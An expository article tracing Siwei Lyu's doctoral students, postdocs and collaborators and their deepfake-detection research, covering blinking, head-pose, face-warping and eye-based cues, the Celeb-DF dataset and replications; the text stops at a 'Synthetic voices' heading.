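# Siwei Lyu's students and collaborators and their influence on media forensics

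## Lyu's laboratories and the people who trained in them

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, a campus of the State University of New York. He works on media forensics, the study of how to tell whether someone has altered or synthesised an image, video or recording. He earned his doctorate in 2005 at Dartmouth College, where he began publishing with Hany Farid on hidden messages in images, authenticating art and telling photographs from computer graphics. In his thesis, *Natural image statistics for digital image forensics* (Lyu, 2005), he approached all three problems in much the same way, by measuring the statistical regularities of photographs and then training a classifier on the measurements. Lyu's biography on his Buffalo page lists him as founding director of the Computer Vision and Machine Learning Lab at the University at Albany, where he worked from 2008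 to 2020. He then moved to Buffalo and founded the UB Media Forensic Lab, which he still directs.

Many of the deepfake papers from the two laboratories have a first author other than Lyu, and these people had different relationships with him. Some wrote their dissertations under him. Lyu was only a committee member for Hui Guo, Ming-Ching Chang was a faculty colleague, and Xin Yang appears on no list of his students. These differences matter for judging influence. A former student who keeps testing detectors on data built with Lyu is continuing earlier work, whereas use of the same data by a laboratory with no tie to either of them is adoption.

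### Deepfakes, detectors and AUC

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) made or altered so that it passes for real. The word appeared about a decade after Lyu's Albany laboratory opened. In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Lyu (2019) traced it to a Reddit account that began posting synthetic pornographic videos in late 2017. Those videos were face swaps, in which software generates one person's face and pastes it onto another person's head. The word soon covered other techniques, such as "head puppetry", in which software uses a video of one person's head to animate a synthetic video of someone else's.

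Some fake images show people who do not exist. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator trained against a second network, can produce them. The generator turns random numbers into an image, such as a face, and the second network classifies a mixture of real and generated faces as one or the other. Training adjusts both networks after every round. It includes no explicit rule that pupils are round or that a person's two eyes should reflect the same lamp. The generator learns such regularities only to the extent that the second network detects violations of them, so errors can remain for forensic researchers to look for.

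A detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of media is to be fake. Researchers often compare detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item. For example, if a detector gives three fake videos scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top two fakes outscore all three real videos and the third outscores two. The fake therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

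AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUC would still be 0.89, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch no fakes instead of two. So a detector with an excellent AUC can still be useless to someone who needs a yes or no answer, unless somebody has also worked out a suitable threshold.

Lyu studied AUC as well as using it to measure performance. From 2016 he published with Yiming Ying on algorithms that train a model to maximise AUC directly. Ying later supervised Shu Hu's master's degree in mathematics at Albany.

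### Eleven doctorates

In a CV dated January 27, Lyu (2026) names eleven people who completed doctorates with him. His first-page summary gives the total as nine, which was correct before the last two graduated.

| Name | Doctorate | Subject of dissertation | First job | Later post listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xunyu Pan | Albany, 2011 | Digital image forensics | Frostburg State University | Tenured there |
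| Amanda Danko | Albany, 2015 | Visual saliency (what draws the eye) | USAA Research | University of Texas, San Antonio |
| Xin Wang | Albany, 2015 | Topic analysis | CuraCloud | None |
| Yueming Yang | Albany, 2015 | Photometric reconstruction | Mount Holyoke College | Baldwin Wallace University |
| Wenbo Li | Albany, 2019 | Recognising human activity | Samsung Research | None |
| Yuezun Li | Albany, 2020 | AI-generated fake media | Postdoc, Buffalo | Ocean University of China |
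| Ehab AlBadawy | Albany, 2022 | Synthetic speech and its detection | Amazon or Meta | None |
| Lipeng Ke | Buffalo, 2022 | Generating faces from text | Amazon | None |
| Shu Hu | Buffalo, 2022 | Rank-based losses | Postdoc, Carnegie Mellon | Purdue University |
| Mihir Chauhan | Buffalo, 2024 | Handwriting verification | Amazon | None |
| Yan Ju | Buffalo, 2025 | Detecting AI-generated content | Walmart | None |

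Four of the eleven dissertations, those by Pan, Yuezun Li, AlBadawy and Ju, are on media forensics. Chauhan's is on forensic document examination, an older kind of forensics. Seven graduates went first to companies and four to universities. Danko later moved to a university, bringing that number to five. AlBadawy's first employer is uncertain, because Lyu lists Amazon and Chang, who also lists AlBadawy as a student, gives Meta.

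Nine years separate the first forensics dissertation from the second, and the four people who graduated in between wrote on other topics. The Albany laboratory was a general computer-vision group that worked on forensics but also did a great deal of object tracking and pose estimation. Dissertation titles are a poor guide to what people did afterwards. Hu's dissertation is about loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's error during training, but Hu is one of the two graduates who now run forensics research groups.

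Lyu lists five more doctoral students as working in Buffalo in early 2026. The University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu* page also lists a sixth, Jialing Cai.

### Xunyu Pan and forgery by hand

Pan's dissertation, which won a university award at Albany, dealt with forgeries made in an image editor. In one kind, a forger hides an object by cloning a patch of background from elsewhere in the same picture. In two 2010 papers, Pan and Lyu looked for the clone by matching image features, which are numerical descriptions of small distinctive spots, designed to stay stable when the patch is rotated or resized. Few spots in an unaltered photograph have a close match, but a cloned region produces a cluster of matches, all displaced in the same way. The approach works poorly on a patch of clear sky, which has hardly any distinctive spots to match.

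The other kind is the splice, where the pasted material comes from a different photograph. Every photograph has some random noise, and its strength varies with the camera, the exposure and the processing. Pan, Lyu and Xing Zhang, a master's student, estimated the noise in each region of an image, without the original picture, and flagged regions that did not match their surroundings. The University at Albany's *Scientists Develop Method for Authenticating Digital Images by Analyzing 'Noise'* (2012) illustrated this with a doctored photograph of Tiger Woods using a flamingo as a golf club, in which the noise was low in the golfer and high in the flamingo.

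A face swap is also a splice, though a neural network generates the inserted part. *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, a 2019 paper by Yang, Yuezun Li and Lyu, starts from that observation. Lyu is the obvious link between Pan's work and the deepfake work. Pan's last listed paper with Lyu dates from 2014, so it would be too much to credit Pan with influencing the later research. But researchers in the laboratory were asking how forgers assembled pictures, and what the assembly disturbed, well before deepfakes appeared.

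### Li, Chang, Hu, Guo and Yang

Yuezun Li came to Albany in 2015 as Lyu's doctoral student, with Chang as co-adviser. The University at Albany (2018) credited the three with a method for detecting fake videos by their subjects' blinking, and Li was later first author of the Celeb-DF collection of deepfake videos. After graduating in 2020, Li worked briefly in Buffalo. Lyu lists this as a postdoc from 2020 to 2021, while Li lists it as a senior research scientist post from September to November 2020. Li has been at Ocean University of China, in Qingdao, since December 2020 and became associate professor there in January 2026. Li's publication list for 2025 still includes several papers with Lyu, as well as others without him.

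Chang collaborated with Lyu but was never his student. He took his doctorate at Brown University in 2008, worked on computer vision at GE's research centre for eight years, and became an assistant professor at Albany in September 2016. He and Lyu had worked together before that appointment. Chang taught at Albany as an adjunct from 2012, and both men list the same National Institute of Justice video-analysis grant for 2013 to 2015. Chang counts six of Lyu's eleven graduates as jointly supervised: Yuezun Li, Hu, Ke, Wenbo Li, Yueming Yang and Xin Wang. Each professor also lists AlBadawy as his own student, so seven of the eleven had two advisers.

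Hu arrived at Albany in 2018 and followed Lyu to Buffalo, finishing there in 2022 with the department's prize for best dissertation. Hu lists Lyu and Feng Chen as advisers at Albany, and Lyu as adviser at Buffalo. Hu then spent a postdoctoral year at Carnegie Mellon under George Chen, and the two published on fairness, or whether a model errs more often for some demographic groups than for others. That work seems to have influenced Lyu's research, since no title on his publication list mentions fairness before a 2024 deepfake paper that he wrote with both of them. Hu joined the faculty in Indianapolis in 2023. According to Purdue University, Hu is now an assistant professor there and directs its Machine Learning and Media Forensics Lab.

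Guo's Albany dissertation, *Exposing GAN-generated faces using deep neural network* (2022), was on detecting generated faces by their pupils and irises. Chang chaired the committee, and Lyu sat on it with two others. Lyu was nonetheless close to the research, having published the pupil method with Guo, Hu, Chang and others in *EYES TELL ALL*. No later post for Guo is documented. A 2025 paper with Hu, Xin Wang and Lyu lists a Guo of the same name, very probably the same person, but the author list does not show where Guo works.

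Xin Yang's role in the laboratories is the hardest to establish. Yang was first author of the head-pose paper, which has about 1,100 citations in Scopus, and of a second 2019 paper on GAN-generated faces. Li's publication list also includes Yang as second author of the Celeb-DF paper, but the entry in Lyu's CV omits Yang. Neither Lyu nor Chang lists Yang as a graduate. Lyu counts seven master's students with theses but names only two, so Yang could be one of the other five, though that is a guess. No later post for Yang is documented, and the name is common enough that searches return many other people. Xin Wang, who received a doctorate from Albany in 2015 and has co-written many later papers with Lyu and Hu, is a different person.

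### Postdocs, visitors and the DARPA project

Six postdocs, including Yuezun Li, have worked with Lyu. Shan Jia came to Buffalo from Wuhan University in 2021 with a dissertation on face spoofing, and became the laboratory's assistant director in 2023. Since October 2024, Jia has been a software engineer on YouTube's Trust & Safety team, working on misinformation and synthetic media. Jia's move is the clearest case of someone taking the laboratory's training to a platform that has to deal with deepfakes daily. Jia told the University at Buffalo (2023) that the laboratory reports only whether its analysis found signs that AI generated an item, and does not declare the item real or fake. Lyu taught the group to stay neutral, Jia said, because a forensic researcher should not mislead people.

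Baoyuan Wu visited from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2013 and 2014 and worked with Lyu on image labelling and face tracking. Years later, he published with Lyu again, this time on deepfakes. Honggang Qi, of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, visited in 2017 and 2018 and became a co-author of Celeb-DF.

Some of these people were also connected through Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It sought to detect errors of meaning because, according to DARPA's *SemaFor* page, generators that learn purely from data tend to make them, whereas a forger with modest extra resources can often fool a detector that relies on statistical fingerprints. DARPA (2021) gave the example of a news story about a protest, with a photograph and a video. Software might check whether the pictures show the place named in the story and whether the text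 fits the mood of the crowd. Four teams were to write algorithms to detect manipulation, check where an item really came from and judge the intent behind it.

The software company Kitware led one team, whose system was called Semantic Information Defender. Kitware (2021) argued that the defender has an advantage because a forger must get every detail of meaning right, while a defender needs to find only one or a few errors. Honest news stories also have wrong captions and stock photographs, which reduces that advantage. Albany and Buffalo were two of the seven subcontractors. For 2020 to 2024, Lyu lists $448,000 for the project and Chang lists $339,000. Chang puts the project's total at $13 million. If both sums came out of that total, the two laboratories received about six percent of it.

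Dawei Du, a postdoc whom Lyu and Chang supervised jointly at Albany, joined Kitware in early 2020, but the move probably did not carry Lyu's influence on media forensics there. Albany was already a Kitware subcontractor on a video-analysis programme in 2018, before Du's move, and the papers Du highlights from the Kitware years are on other problems in computer vision, such as detecting, tracking and counting objects in drone footage. Hu's move to Purdue, which led another of the four teams, does not show such influence either, since Hu arrived only in 2023.

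Kitware named the FBI, the State Department and several military and intelligence bodies as examples of its intended users. In DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses*, SemaFor manager Wil Corvey described the Digital Safety Research Institute, which tests and evaluates products, as an ideal fit for moving the technology into practice. The subcontracts are good evidence that a major contractor wanted Lyu's and Chang's expertise, but the grants do not show whether any analyst ever ran a detector from Albany or Buffalo.

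## 2018 to 2020: the Albany detectors and the Celeb-DF test set

Between June and November 2018, Lyu's group at Albany posted papers on three detectors for face swaps. Each detector relies on a forensic cue, a specific flaw introduced at a particular step in making the fake.

Most face-swap software of the time used the method that Li, Yang and colleagues described in *Celeb-DF* (2019). For every frame, the program finds the face and marks landmarks such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose. It uses these to turn and scale the face to a standard position, then passes a small crop to a neural network with two parts. An encoder compresses the crop into a list of numbers that captures expression but not identity, and a decoder turns those numbers back into a face. Everyone shares one encoder, but each person has a separate decoder, so running Alice's expression through Bob's decoder produces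 Bob's face with Alice's expression. The program then warps the new face to fit the head in the video, trims it with a mask and smooths the edge.

### Blinking

Early generators had few examples of blinking to learn from because they learned a person's face from photographs, and few photographs show closed eyes. In *In Ictu Oculi* (Latin for "in the blink of an eye"), Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) estimated that a photograph with an exposure of a thirtieth of a second has about a 7.5 percent chance of catching someone mid-blink. Closed eyes are even rarer in photographs online.

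The detector counts blinks. It aligns the face in each frame, crops a rectangle around each eye and passes the crops to a network in sequence. One part of the network extracts visual features from each crop. Another part, a long short-term memory, carries information forward from earlier frames, which helps when a single frame is ambiguous, because an eye that has just blinked is probably open in the next few frames. The network outputs the probability that the eye is closed, and a peak above 0.5 that lasts fewer than seven frames counts as a blink.

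The researchers trained the network on photographs of open and closed eyes and on 40 web videos that they had labelled frame by frame. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on ten more videos. A version without the memory scored 0.98, so reading whole sequences added little. These scores measure how well the network told open eyes from closed ones, not how well it detected fake videos.

Li and colleagues made 49 face swaps from 49 real interviews and presentations. The detector found 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. The researchers took ten blinks a minute as normal, and every fake fell below that rate. But the clips averaged only ten seconds, and someone who blinks ten times a minute blinks once or twice in that time, so a real clip could easily fall below that rate too.

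Gizmodo, New Scientist and The Register had all covered the method by 20 June 2018, according to the University at Albany's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018). The researchers warned in their June paper that a skilled forger could get around it by adding realistic blinks. In slides for a December talk, Li, Chang and Lyu wrote that the simplest way to do this was to train the generator on video frames instead of photographs.

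*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) called the blinking observation clever but reported that the next generation of generators included blinking soon after the method became public, making the detector less effective. The paper described this as somewhat predictable. Farid had been Lyu's doctoral adviser, so the assessment was hardly hostile.

### Head pose

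A face swap replaces only the middle of the face, so the outline of the cheeks and chin still belongs to the original person. People's faces differ in structure, and the generator is not constrained to place the new eyes and nose exactly where the old ones were. In *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, Yang, Li and Lyu measured an average shift of about 1.5 pixels in a crop 64 pixels wide. The shift is hard to see, but they expected it to distort estimates of which way the head is pointing.

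The detector estimates the head's pose by fitting a three-dimensional model of an average face to the image. It searches for the rotation and position at which the model's landmarks, projected as a camera would project them, fall closest to the landmarks in the image. It does this once with 38 landmarks from the whole face and once with 21 from the central region. On a real face, the two estimates should nearly agree.

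Suppose the whole face gives the direction (0, 0, 1), straight ahead, and the central region gives (0.28, 0, 0.96), turned about 16 degrees to one side. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, 0 × 0.28 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.96 = 0.96. The cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, whereas two identical directions would give 0. In the researchers' data, real faces mostly stayed below 0.02 and most fakes fell between 0.02 and 0.08, so the face in this example would look fake.

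A direction vector leaves out some of the head's rotation and all of its position. The final detector therefore passes the full differences in rotation and position to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. The researchers trained it on 35 real and 35 fake videos from the blinking work, a collection now called UADFV, and tested it on the remaining 14 of each. The AUC was 0.890 for single frames and 0.974 for whole videos. With the direction vectors alone, the single-frame AUC was 0.738.

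Agarwal and colleagues agreed that the method worked on face swaps but noted that it misses videos in which a forger changes only the lips or animates the whole head. The method drew a more damaging criticism two years later.

### Why the head-pose result did not hold up

Lutz and Bassett, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, re-ran the detector in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses* (2021). They first reproduced the good result, getting an AUC of about 0.98 on UADFV with both the original trained model and one they trained themselves, and then examined what produced the score.

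Part of the classifier's performance came from an error in the pose estimates. The landmarks on a face lie almost in a plane, so two poses fit the image about equally well. In one of them, the camera views the landmarks through the back of the head. At least one of the two estimates was flipped to this pose in 96 percent of the UADFV training frames. In 33 percent, one estimate was flipped and the other was correct, which produced a large difference between them. Of these frames, 78 percent were fake, compared with 38 percent of the rest, so the classifier could score well by detecting the error. When Lutz and Bassett corrected the flipped poses, the AUC fell to 0.88.

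Another problem with UADFV was that every fake in it has the face of the actor Nicolas Cage. Lutz and Bassett gave the original model 111 real photographs, 56 of Cage and 55 of other celebrities, and it reliably classified the real Cage as fake. They also tried the method on videos from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. When the same people appeared in training and testing, each shown only in real videos or only in fakes, the AUC was 0.18 higher than when the test used new people, on whom the detector did no better than guessing. Lutz and Bassett worried that such a detector could judge people by facial structure related to age, race or gender.

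On four newer collections, the original model scored between 0.46 and 0.54. Retraining on each collection and correcting the poses gave scores from 0.28 to 0.63, so the flipped poses were not the only problem. The method also assumes that a swap moves the inner landmarks and leaves the outer ones in place. But landmark software is trained on unaltered faces and tends to place all the points where they would form a plausible face. When Lutz and Bassett tried a doctored photograph with a tiny inner face inside a normal head, the software moved the outline inwards too. Such shifts can hide the mismatch that the detector is supposed to measure.

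The replication is convincing because it reproduces the published score before offering another explanation for it. It shows only that this way of measuring poses cannot determine whether they are consistent in swapped faces.

### Face warping and training without deepfakes

*Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* (Li and Lyu, 2018) presented a detector that held up better, and its training method mattered more than its scores. The deepfake generator produces small faces of a fixed size. The software must stretch and rotate each one to fit the video, so the face differs in sharpness from the hair, neck and background around it.

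Li and Lyu realised that they could imitate this flaw without making any deepfakes. They collected 24,442 real face images and turned some of them into pseudo-fakes, which are real images altered to have a deepfake's flaws. The steps were:

1. Find the face and align it to a standard position at several sizes.
2. Pick one size at random and blur the face slightly.
3. Warp the blurred face back into the original photograph.

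The person, expression and lighting stay the same, but the face no longer matches the sharpness of its surroundings. Li and Lyu sometimes kept the whole warped square and sometimes only a polygon from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth, because face-swap programs trim faces differently. They also varied brightness, contrast and sharpness in all the images. During training, the program converted a random half of each batch into pseudo-fakes, so the network kept getting new examples. Making pseudo-fakes took only ordinary image processing, while training a real deepfake generator took about 72 hours on a graphics card.

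The best of four networks reached an AUC of 0.974 on single frames from UADFV. On DeepfakeTIMIT, a collection from another group, it scored 0.999 for fakes with 64-pixel faces and 0.932 for fakes with 128-pixel faces. If the cue depends on stretching, the score should be lower for larger generated faces, because they need less of it. The lower score also suggests that a forger could beat the detector by generating larger faces.

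### Celeb-DF

Lyu told the House subcommittee in September 2019 that detectors were promisingly accurate on benchmark collections but nobody had yet tested them on real-life deepfakes. The benchmark fakes were often poor, with visible seams, mismatched colours and bits of the original face showing through. Celeb-DF was meant to provide better ones. It has 590 real YouTube clips, mostly about 13 seconds long, of 59 celebrities, and 5,639 fakes made by swapping the celebrities' faces.

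Li and colleagues kept the standard recipe but fixed its worst flaws:

- **Resolution.** A larger encoder and decoder produced faces 256 pixels wide instead of 64 or 128.
- **Colour.** They randomly changed the colours of the training faces, so that the network learned to copy the colours of its input, and then matched each generated face to the original skin tone.
- **Masks.** They generated more of the area around the face, enough to cover the original features, and drew a smoother mask that reached further down the cheeks and chin.
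- **Flicker.** They smoothed the positions of the landmarks over time, so that the face did not jitter from frame to frame.

To check the improvement, they compared the head in each fake frame with the same head in the original video, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Celeb-DF averaged 0.92, and the older collections averaged between 0.80 and 0.88. The score is only a rough guide to quality because it also falls when a swap changes the person's appearance, which every successful swap does.

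They then ran thirteen versions of existing detectors on Celeb-DF and on the older collections, without retraining them. The table gives the AUC on single frames for six of the thirteen. The three from other groups are neural networks trained on real and fake faces, with no particular cue built in.

| Detector | UADFV | DeepfakeTIMIT (128-pixel faces) | FaceForensics++ | Facebook challenge preview | Celeb-DF |
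|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose (Albany) | 0.890 | 0.532 | 0.473 | 0.559 | 0.546 |
| Face warping (Albany) | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.727 | 0.569 |
| Improved face warping (Albany) | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.930 | 0.755 | 0.646 |
| Meso4 | 0.843 | 0.684 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.548 |
| Capsule | 0.613 | 0.744 | 0.966 | 0.533 | 0.575 |
| Xception (medium compression) | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.997 | 0.722 | 0.653 |

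The best score among the thirteen detectors on Celeb-DF was 0.655, where guessing would score 0.5. The Albany researchers published these results for their own detectors too. Their head-pose detector scored close to guessing on every collection except UADFV, and Lutz and Bassett explained why two years later. The improved face-warping detector had the best average across all the collections, but heavy recompression of the Celeb-DF videos, of the kind that happens when people share them online, lowered its score from 0.646 to 0.472.

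These results are from 2019 and are weak evidence of what a current detector can do. They were important then because Xception, which was almost perfect on FaceForensics++, the dataset it had trained on, did much worse on Facebook's videos and on Celeb-DF. Testing a detector on fakes from a different dataset than the one it trained on is called a cross-dataset test. It is a better guide to practical use, since forgers may not use the software that made the training set.

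Celeb-DF's fakes were more convincing than earlier ones and also differed from the fakes used to train detectors, so a low score does not show which difference caused it. The face-warping detector was never trained on deepfakes, but its score still fell from 0.974 on UADFV to 0.569 on Celeb-DF, probably because larger faces and better blending removed much of the warping it relied on. For Xception, the difference from its training data probably played a bigger part.

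Celeb-DF was one of several reasons researchers turned to cross-dataset tests. It was public, difficult and small enough for a university laboratory to use. Several earlier papers had already found that detectors failed on new kinds of forgery, and Google and Facebook released large collections of their own within about two months of Celeb-DF.

### Pseudo-fakes in other laboratories

In December 2019, researchers from Peking University and Microsoft extended the pseudo-fake approach in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*. The paper focuses on the step where a forger blends a new face into an existing picture. Two photographs have different noise and compression patterns, so the join between them should be detectable however the forger made the face.

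To create a training example, the program takes a real face and finds the 100 faces with the most similar landmarks in a random subset of the other training videos. It picks one of these at random, matches its average colour to the first face and blends it into the first photograph through a soft mask. The mask's value at each pixel, M, is 1 where only the inserted face shows, 0 where only the background shows, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. The network then has to output an image with brightness 4 × M × (1 − M) at each pixel. This is 0 inside and outside the face and reaches 1 where M is 0.5, so a bright line appears along the join. For a real photograph, the correct output is a black image.

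*Face X-ray* cites Li and Lyu's detector as related work that also trains without generated fakes. It adds that the detector works only on deepfakes of the kind its training images imitate, and not on manipulations such as Face2Face, which changes a person's expression. The citation shows that the Microsoft group knew of the Albany method, which was a year older, but not that they got the idea from it. They also trained their detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on the first release of Celeb-DF, which had 795 fakes. This cross-dataset test by an outside group, within months of Celeb-DF's release, is better evidence of adoption than the resemblance between the methods.

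*Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) simplified the method. The program makes two copies of a photograph, alters them slightly so that their colour or fine detail no longer matches, and blends one into the other through a deformed mask. The result shows one person in one pose, with only faint traces of the join. The reasoning was that generated faces would match the surrounding picture more and more closely, so a detector should train on examples where the difference is already small. Using a single photograph also avoids the search for a matching face, which takes longer as the collection grows.

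In one respect, the self-blended images method is closer to Li and Lyu's than to *Face X-ray*, because it too makes a pseudo-fake by altering a single face and putting it back. Its own influence on later work is easier to establish. *FSBI* (2024) uses it to produce training images, then extracts patterns at different frequencies before classifying them. All of these methods rely on a join or a mismatch inside the picture, so there is little for them to detect when a generator produces the entire image.

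### Use and citation

Celeb-DF became a standard test. *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey, called it one of the most challenging public collections and used its official test set of 178 real and 340 fake videos. Lutz and Bassett included it among the four newer collections in their replication. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), the paper on its successor, described the original as commonly used but too limited, with only one method of making fakes.

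Scores on Celeb-DF are not always comparable. *PUDD* (2024), for example, trained on all 590 real videos and tested on all 5,639 fakes instead of the official 518-video test set. The collection is also limited in what it can show about different groups of people, since 88 percent of its celebrities are white.

All of this work is highly cited. Scopus, a database of academic publications, listed 1,502 citations for Celeb-DF in May 2026 and 945 for *In Ictu Oculi* in July 2026, and the count for the head-pose paper was between the two. Li claims more than 1,500 citations for each of these three papers and for the face-warping paper. The CV in which Li gives these figures links to Google Scholar, which generally counts more kinds of documents than Scopus.

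These counts include very different kinds of citation. Groups that tested their detectors on Celeb-DF used the Albany researchers' work, but those that only listed the blinking paper among earlier methods or copied a baseline score into a table may never have run an Albany detector. Agarwal and colleagues cited the blinking method partly to say that generators had overtaken it. The head-pose paper had nearly 200 citations when Lutz and Bassett refuted it in 2021, so most of its citations came afterward.

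## 2020 to 2024: eye cues, voices and public tools from Buffalo and Albany

By 2020 people were using GAN portraits as profile pictures for fake social media accounts. These portraits have no pasted-in face for the Albany detectors to find. Lyu's group, whose first deepfake cue had been blinking, went back to the eyes to look for a way to detect them.

### Reflections in the two corneas

The cornea, the clear layer over the iris and pupil, acts as a small curved mirror. In a portrait, it usually reflects windows or lamps as a few bright spots. Two eyes facing the same lights should have spots of roughly the same shape in the same places. Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, noticed that StyleGAN2, then the leading face generator, often gave the two eyes spots that differed in number, shape or position.

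In 2008 Micah Johnson and Farid had used such reflections to work out the direction of the light and so expose composite photographs. The group's survey, *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), also describes a method for detecting early GAN faces, whose reflections were either missing or a plain white blob. StyleGAN2 had largely corrected that problem, so Hu and colleagues worked with the flaws that remained.

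Their program crops each eye and finds the circular edge of the cornea. It keeps only the pixels that are brighter than the surrounding iris, then lays one eye's bright spots over the other's and calculates their intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels covered by both sets of spots divided by the number covered by at least one. If the left eye has 40 bright pixels, the right eye has 50, and 30 overlap, the two sets cover 60 pixels and the score is 30/60, or 0.5. Identical spots score 1, and a low score suggests that a GAN generated the face.

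The real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from a photo-sharing site, and the fakes from a website that displays StyleGAN2 faces. The 2020 paper plots both groups' scores, which separate clearly, but gives no AUC or error rate.

The method assumes what Hu and colleagues call the portrait setting, in which the person faces the camera and the lights are all far away and visible to both eyes. A lamp close to the face or off to one side can give a real person mismatched reflections and cause a false alarm. If the eyes show no reflections, the program has nothing to compare.

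### The shape of the pupil

In *EYES TELL ALL*, Guo and colleagues used the shape of the pupil, a cue that does not need a reflection. A healthy pupil is nearly circular and looks like an ellipse when photographed from an angle. The pupils in StyleGAN2's faces often had ragged or lopsided edges, which a person can see by zooming in.

The detector uses a neural network to mark which pixels belong to the pupil, fits the closest ellipse to the pupil's outline, and measures how well the two shapes agree. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) is not sensitive enough to small differences at the edge, because the middle of the pupil always lies inside the ellipse and makes up most of the overlap. Guo and colleagues therefore used Boundary IoU, which counts only the pixels inside each shape that lie within a set distance of its edge, in this case four pixels.

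Suppose the pupil and the ellipse each cover 700 pixels and share 640. Together they cover 700 + 700 − 640 = 760 pixels, so the ordinary IoU is 640/760, or 0.84. If the four-pixel rim of each shape contains 330 pixels and the rims share 250, the rims together cover 410 pixels. The Boundary IoU is then 250/410, or 0.61, much lower than the ordinary IoU for the same ragged pupil.

The average score for the two eyes gave an AUC of 0.91 on 1,600 real and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces. Guo and colleagues used only images from which the program could extract the eyes and pupils, and they chose the four-pixel distance because it worked best in their experiments. Both choices probably make this AUC a little higher than it would be on new images.

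Some eye diseases and infections make real pupils irregular, so the detector can flag a genuine photograph of a patient as fake. Uneven lighting, a steep camera angle or anything covering part of the eye can also distort the pupil's outline before the program fits an ellipse to it.

Small images are a problem for both eye cues. The test images were 1,024 pixels wide. A pupil 30 pixels across at that size would be only about six pixels across in a profile picture 200 pixels wide, and a four-pixel rim would cover all of it. A forger can also generate many faces and pick one whose eyes look right. Guo and colleagues found irregular pupils in pictures from several other GANs and called the flaw universal, "at least for now". But image generation doesn't inherently produce irregular pupils, so a better generator could remove this cue, as StyleGAN2 removed the white blobs.

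### Learning the differences between irises

A fixed rule about reflections fails when the head turns. In *Robust Attentive Deep Neural Network for Detecting GAN-Generated Faces*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) replaced the rule with a network that learns which differences between the two irises matter. A program first cuts out the irises and resizes them to 96 by 96 pixels. The network then classifies the pair using an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others. On fake faces the weight tended to fall on the reflections, while on real faces it spread across the whole iris.

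The researchers also changed how the network learned. Real portraits far outnumber GAN portraits online, and a network trained on such a mixture can be right most of the time by calling nearly everything real. They added a penalty based on AUC, a subject Lyu had already studied with Ying. It applies whenever a fake face does not score higher than a real one by at least a set margin. If the margin is 0.6 and the fake scores 0.7 against 0.5 for the real face, the lead of 0.2 is 0.4 too small, and the penalty is 0.4 squared, or 0.16.

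With equal numbers of real and fake faces, the iris network's AUC rounded to 1.00, but Xception, an ordinary image classifier, reached 0.99. With five real faces for every fake, the iris network had an AUC of 0.98 and detected 85 percent of the fakes, compared with 0.85 and 36 percent for Xception. Without the AUC penalty, the iris network detected only 41 percent, so most of its advantage came from the penalty and not from using the eyes. All the fakes came from StyleGAN2, and the paper includes no cross-dataset test.

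### Checking a face during a video call

Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, used corneal reflections as an active test for video calls. The host briefly displays a simple shape on the shared screen, and the program searches each of the caller's irises for it at several sizes. A real caller's corneas reflect the shape, whereas face-swap software generates eyes without information about what is on the screen. Candice Gerstner and Farid had already proposed varying the screen's brightness and looking for the change on the caller's face, but room lighting and makeup can interfere with that.

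The researchers recorded two people in various rooms over Zoom and made fakes of them with two real-time programs. The shape appeared in the real eyes, and the match in the fake eyes was close to zero. The code took four seconds to process each frame.

Two people are too few to establish an error rate, and the reflection is small and shrinks quickly with distance. Guo and colleagues estimated that it covers about 256 pixels, a square 16 pixels wide, for someone sitting 30 centimetres from a laptop. Their formula gives about 16 pixels, or four by four, at 60 centimetres. In case a forger learns the shape and adds it to the fake eyes, they suggested showing something less predictable, such as the date and time of the meeting, but text would be very hard to read in a reflection this small.

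Other groups have since tried different ways to detect deepfakes in video calls. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks the video for the effect, with a reported accuracy above 95 percent. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tracks where the caller looks, and was right 82.5 percent of the time. Their similar aims don't show that either group got its idea from Buffalo.

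### Synthetic voices

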